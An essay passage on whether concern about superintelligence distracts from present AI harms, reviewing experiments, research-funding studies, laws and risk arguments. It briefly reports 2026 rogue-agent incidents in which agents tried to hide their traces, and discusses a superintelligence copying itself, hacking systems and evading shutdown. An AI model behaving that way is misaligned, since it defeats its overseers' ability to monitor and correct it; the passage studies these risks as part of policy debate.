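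Part of this is a dispute about the word "normal". A more serious objection is that while hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, an AI company can put its own agents to work on the next model within days. The feedback loop that many researchers fear would run inside a few companies, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to hold it back.

The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. They now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because its abilities are so uneven. These are substantial concessions, since their approach relies on companies and governments dealing with each danger in time.

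They stand by their main thesis. They think the incidents support their claim that progress is continuous, because rogue agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. This is true of the cases found so far. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. But the fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

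## Whether attention to superintelligence distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, thinks warnings about superintelligence mainly benefit AI companies. In an October interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said company leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

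The best experiments suggest that warnings about superintelligence don't make the public less worried about present harms. It's much less clear whether they take money, researchers or political effort away from work on those harms, because hardly anyone has measured this.

### The distraction argument

The argument that superintelligence is a distraction has three premises:

1. Attention to superintelligence has grown.
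2. Attention, money and political effort are limited, so this growth displaces work on present harms.
3. Present harms deserve priority.

Attention to superintelligence has grown. In September 2026, UW News described "a new wave of political and societal fear" after a departing Anthropic employee posted about the danger. Most of the dispute is about whether this attention draws focus away from present harms, which could happen in two ways.

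Attention to superintelligence could distract from present harms without anyone intending it. A reporter who spends a week covering extinction risk has no time that week for biased hiring software. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that talk of doom distracts from the harms of data centres and military AI.

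Gebru goes further and accuses companies of using fear of superintelligence to avoid responsibility. In an interview with WIRED, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, she objected to talk of models going rogue. She said that when a bridge collapses, nobody analyses why it decided to collapse, and people instead ask "who is the person who built this bridge to be so flimsy?" She told Democracy Now! that company leaders want to regulate themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

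Some researchers accept part of this argument and still fear advanced AI. Chirag Shah told UW News that he half agreed with Gebru that the big labs were creating a scare, but also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about security threats.

Attention to superintelligence displaces work on present harms only if that work gets less attention or money than it would have otherwise. A falling share isn't enough to prove this. Suppose foundations spend $10 million a year on research into biased AI and nothing on superintelligence, and a new donor then gives $20 million a year for work on superintelligence. Bias research falls from 100% of the total to 33%, but it still gets $10 million. It would be displaced if, for example, the foundations moved $3 million of that money to superintelligence.

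### Effects on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

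Participants then rated the risks in up to three ways: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate risks, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

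The second study came closest to showing a distraction effect. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not reappear in the third and largest study, whose participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

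This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract readers from bias and job loss. But people can rate every risk as worrying, whereas money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. The control group read nothing, while in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about sexual deepfakes. The experiments also tested members of the public, rather than the people who award research grants or draft laws.

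Some people who welcome the result overstate it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how institutions set agendas and divide funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

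Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that such warnings had not led to lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and poor mental health. They wrote before the hacks of 2026, which may have made the warnings more persuasive.

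### What researchers study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six US universities. With the help of AI models, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

The team also searched the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as "clinician" and "misinformation". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives the numbers by subject. When several institutions wrote a paper together, the team split the credit among them.

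| Subject | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, but don't test either explanation.

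The numbers fit the commercial explanation better. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its chatbot is addictive, whether or not anyone fears superintelligence. But relative to their total output, companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors roughly twice as often as universities did, perhaps because customers notice those faults. Universities, which don't sell chatbots, also did little research on most of these subjects. One reason may be that outsiders can't see the companies' records of how people use their products, a problem Strauss and colleagues discuss at length.

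The 4% and 6% also understate the amount of work on present harms. "Bias" was not one of the search words, so a paper on biased models counted only if it also mentioned something like hiring. Growing interest in alignment does not necessarily mean growing interest in superintelligence, because the team's definition of alignment included making models helpful and harmless for today's users. But the team also classified safety papers separately, and by that classification companies had largely stopped working on ethics and bias.

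A review of an older and different set of papers gives less support to the idea that superintelligence dominates safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorts the risks addressed in 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers into eight types. The most common type was noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that a model might misread. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, which included the papers on containing a superintelligence.

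Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on 1 November 2023. They left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the writing on superintelligence appears. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they probably missed many papers on bias. The review shows that safety research covered much more than the risk of extinction, but not how the balance has changed since then.

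The two studies are compatible, because engineers can work on a fault of current systems, such as difficulty with blurred photographs, without studying how people use those systems. Testing whether work on superintelligence displaces work on present harms would require following researchers or grants over time, which neither study did. Bias research has lost something if the people who now work on superintelligence would otherwise have studied bias, but not if they would otherwise have made models more powerful.

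### Laws and voluntary standards

The distraction argument also predicts that politicians will concentrate on future AI and neglect present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that this has not happened. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models, which might prove just as disruptive.

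Lawmakers have addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software and now bans "nudification" tools. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks, which can include loss of control. In autumn 2025 California adopted one law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

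A list of laws doesn't show how much effort governments put into enforcing each one, and officials who understand AI have limited time. The UK's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues think was reasonable for an international meeting, since climate summits also deal with global warming before local air pollution.

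One event in 2026 fits Gebru's accusation better. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from several technology companies signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House, according to 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), a Chinese interview with Gebru. AI executives had spent the previous weeks warning the public that their products could be catastrophic. A company wanting to avoid binding rules would probably welcome a voluntary standard.

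But the timing doesn't prove a motive. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites stricter rules, and may find it harder to convince a court that it could not have foreseen some lesser harm. Without the warnings, there might have been no standard. Gebru's case would be much stronger if companies later cited the standard to argue that courts should not hold them liable for harm to users.

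Risto Uuk, who co-wrote *Examining Popular Arguments*, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, most of which come from 2024 or earlier. The paper's main objection is still sound, because the critics have mostly shown that talk of existential risk and neglect of present harms occur together, not that one causes the other.

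### Research that could serve both aims

Efforts to address superintelligence and present harms compete for money only where they require different work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which technical research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited rated areas from a list of 105. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The team ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

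Monitoring AI agents came fourth, with 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. It is probably the clearest example of research that could serve both aims, because a monitor that detects an agent breaking out of a test could also detect one about to delete a customer's database. Tests of models' hacking skills came fifth. They help defenders against both today's criminals and future systems that might escape. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures.

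The exact ranking isn't reliable. The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from only three people. Respondents rated the areas they knew best, and people tend to think their own field is important.

The survey also doesn't show whether the next $10 million should go to bias research. It defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, so a hiring model that unfairly denies a thousand people an interview would fall far below the threshold. It left out research on policy and society.

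Kasirzadeh and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) both argue that reducing present harms might also lower existential risk. Funders would still have to choose between some projects. Swoboda and colleagues concede, for example, that removing biased and toxic text from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

### The size of the stakes

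Some people agree that resources are limited but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the harms AI does now.

The philosopher Huw Price sets out the principle behind this argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers at the agency thought the real figure was about 1 in 100.

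Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk of AI killing everyone might be about 1 in 10 million, roughly the risk of a serious accident on an airline flight. With 8 billion people alive, even that risk would mean 800 deaths on average.

This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't follow that the risk outweighs present harms, and Price recommends working on both. A funder with $10 million needs to know how much good the money would do, which is a different question from how bad the problem is. Suppose spending the money on safer medical chatbots would save 500 lives. The table shows what it might achieve if spent on preventing extinction instead.

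| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |

If saving lives is all that matters, the funder should fund work on extinction risk in one case and work on chatbots in the other. Nobody can measure which assumed reduction is closer to the truth. Someone who also counts the people who would be born if humanity survived would get much higher numbers in both rows, and might fund work on extinction risk in either case.

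Price answers the complaint that such probabilities are guesswork by arguing that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough estimates from experts. The *Challenger* engineers, for example, had no large statistical trials to go on. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the decision, because doing nothing is also a choice.

A harder objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny chance of an enormous loss always takes priority, anyone can win an argument by inventing a bigger disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The AI Impacts survey supports this, with medians of 5% and 10%, although critics think the wording of its questions led to high answers. Even if the danger is 5%, one grant may reduce it by only a tiny amount, and then the objection applies again.

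### How much anyone can do now

The case for spending money on superintelligence today also depends on whether the work can wait. Some critics think there will be plenty of chances to step in later. Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Others argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that people could switch it off.

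Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence once it was built. It might copy itself to other computers, hack into systems it needed or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. People would therefore have to recognise the danger and stop before building one, which would require companies to cooperate. No leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

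This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as being far better than people at nearly everything, which makes it easy to assume that such a system will defeat any off switch. A real system might be brilliant at mathematics and still have no way to keep a power station running. That possibility is a reason to doubt that escape is certain, but it doesn't justify assuming that late measures would work.

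Another argument for waiting is that AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness and malice, which people already have good reasons to correct. The hacks of 2026 partly support this, since basic precautions would probably have prevented them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

Researchers can do more about loss of control now than ten years ago because they have capable agents to study. Anthropic, for instance, could rerun a real attack with different evidence and see when the model stopped. This makes the work more valuable, though it is uncertain how well lessons from these agents will apply to a superintelligence.

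### Duties to people already harmed

Many critics care about who suffers the harm, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She thinks that waiting for a danger that threatens even the most privileged person in the world implies that harms to everyone else don't matter until then.

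People who work on extinction risk can answer that extinction would also kill the workers AI harms today, and their children. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that only the privileged have reason to fear extinction. It is a less convincing reason to put off helping those workers, because they have a claim on whoever harmed them.

If a hospital's software has denied Black patients the care they needed, the hospital owes them that care. Funding superintelligence research instead wouldn't excuse it from that duty, even if the research would save more lives on average. AI companies have similar duties to people their products have harmed. A foundation that had no part in the harm is freer to fund whatever it thinks will do the most good.
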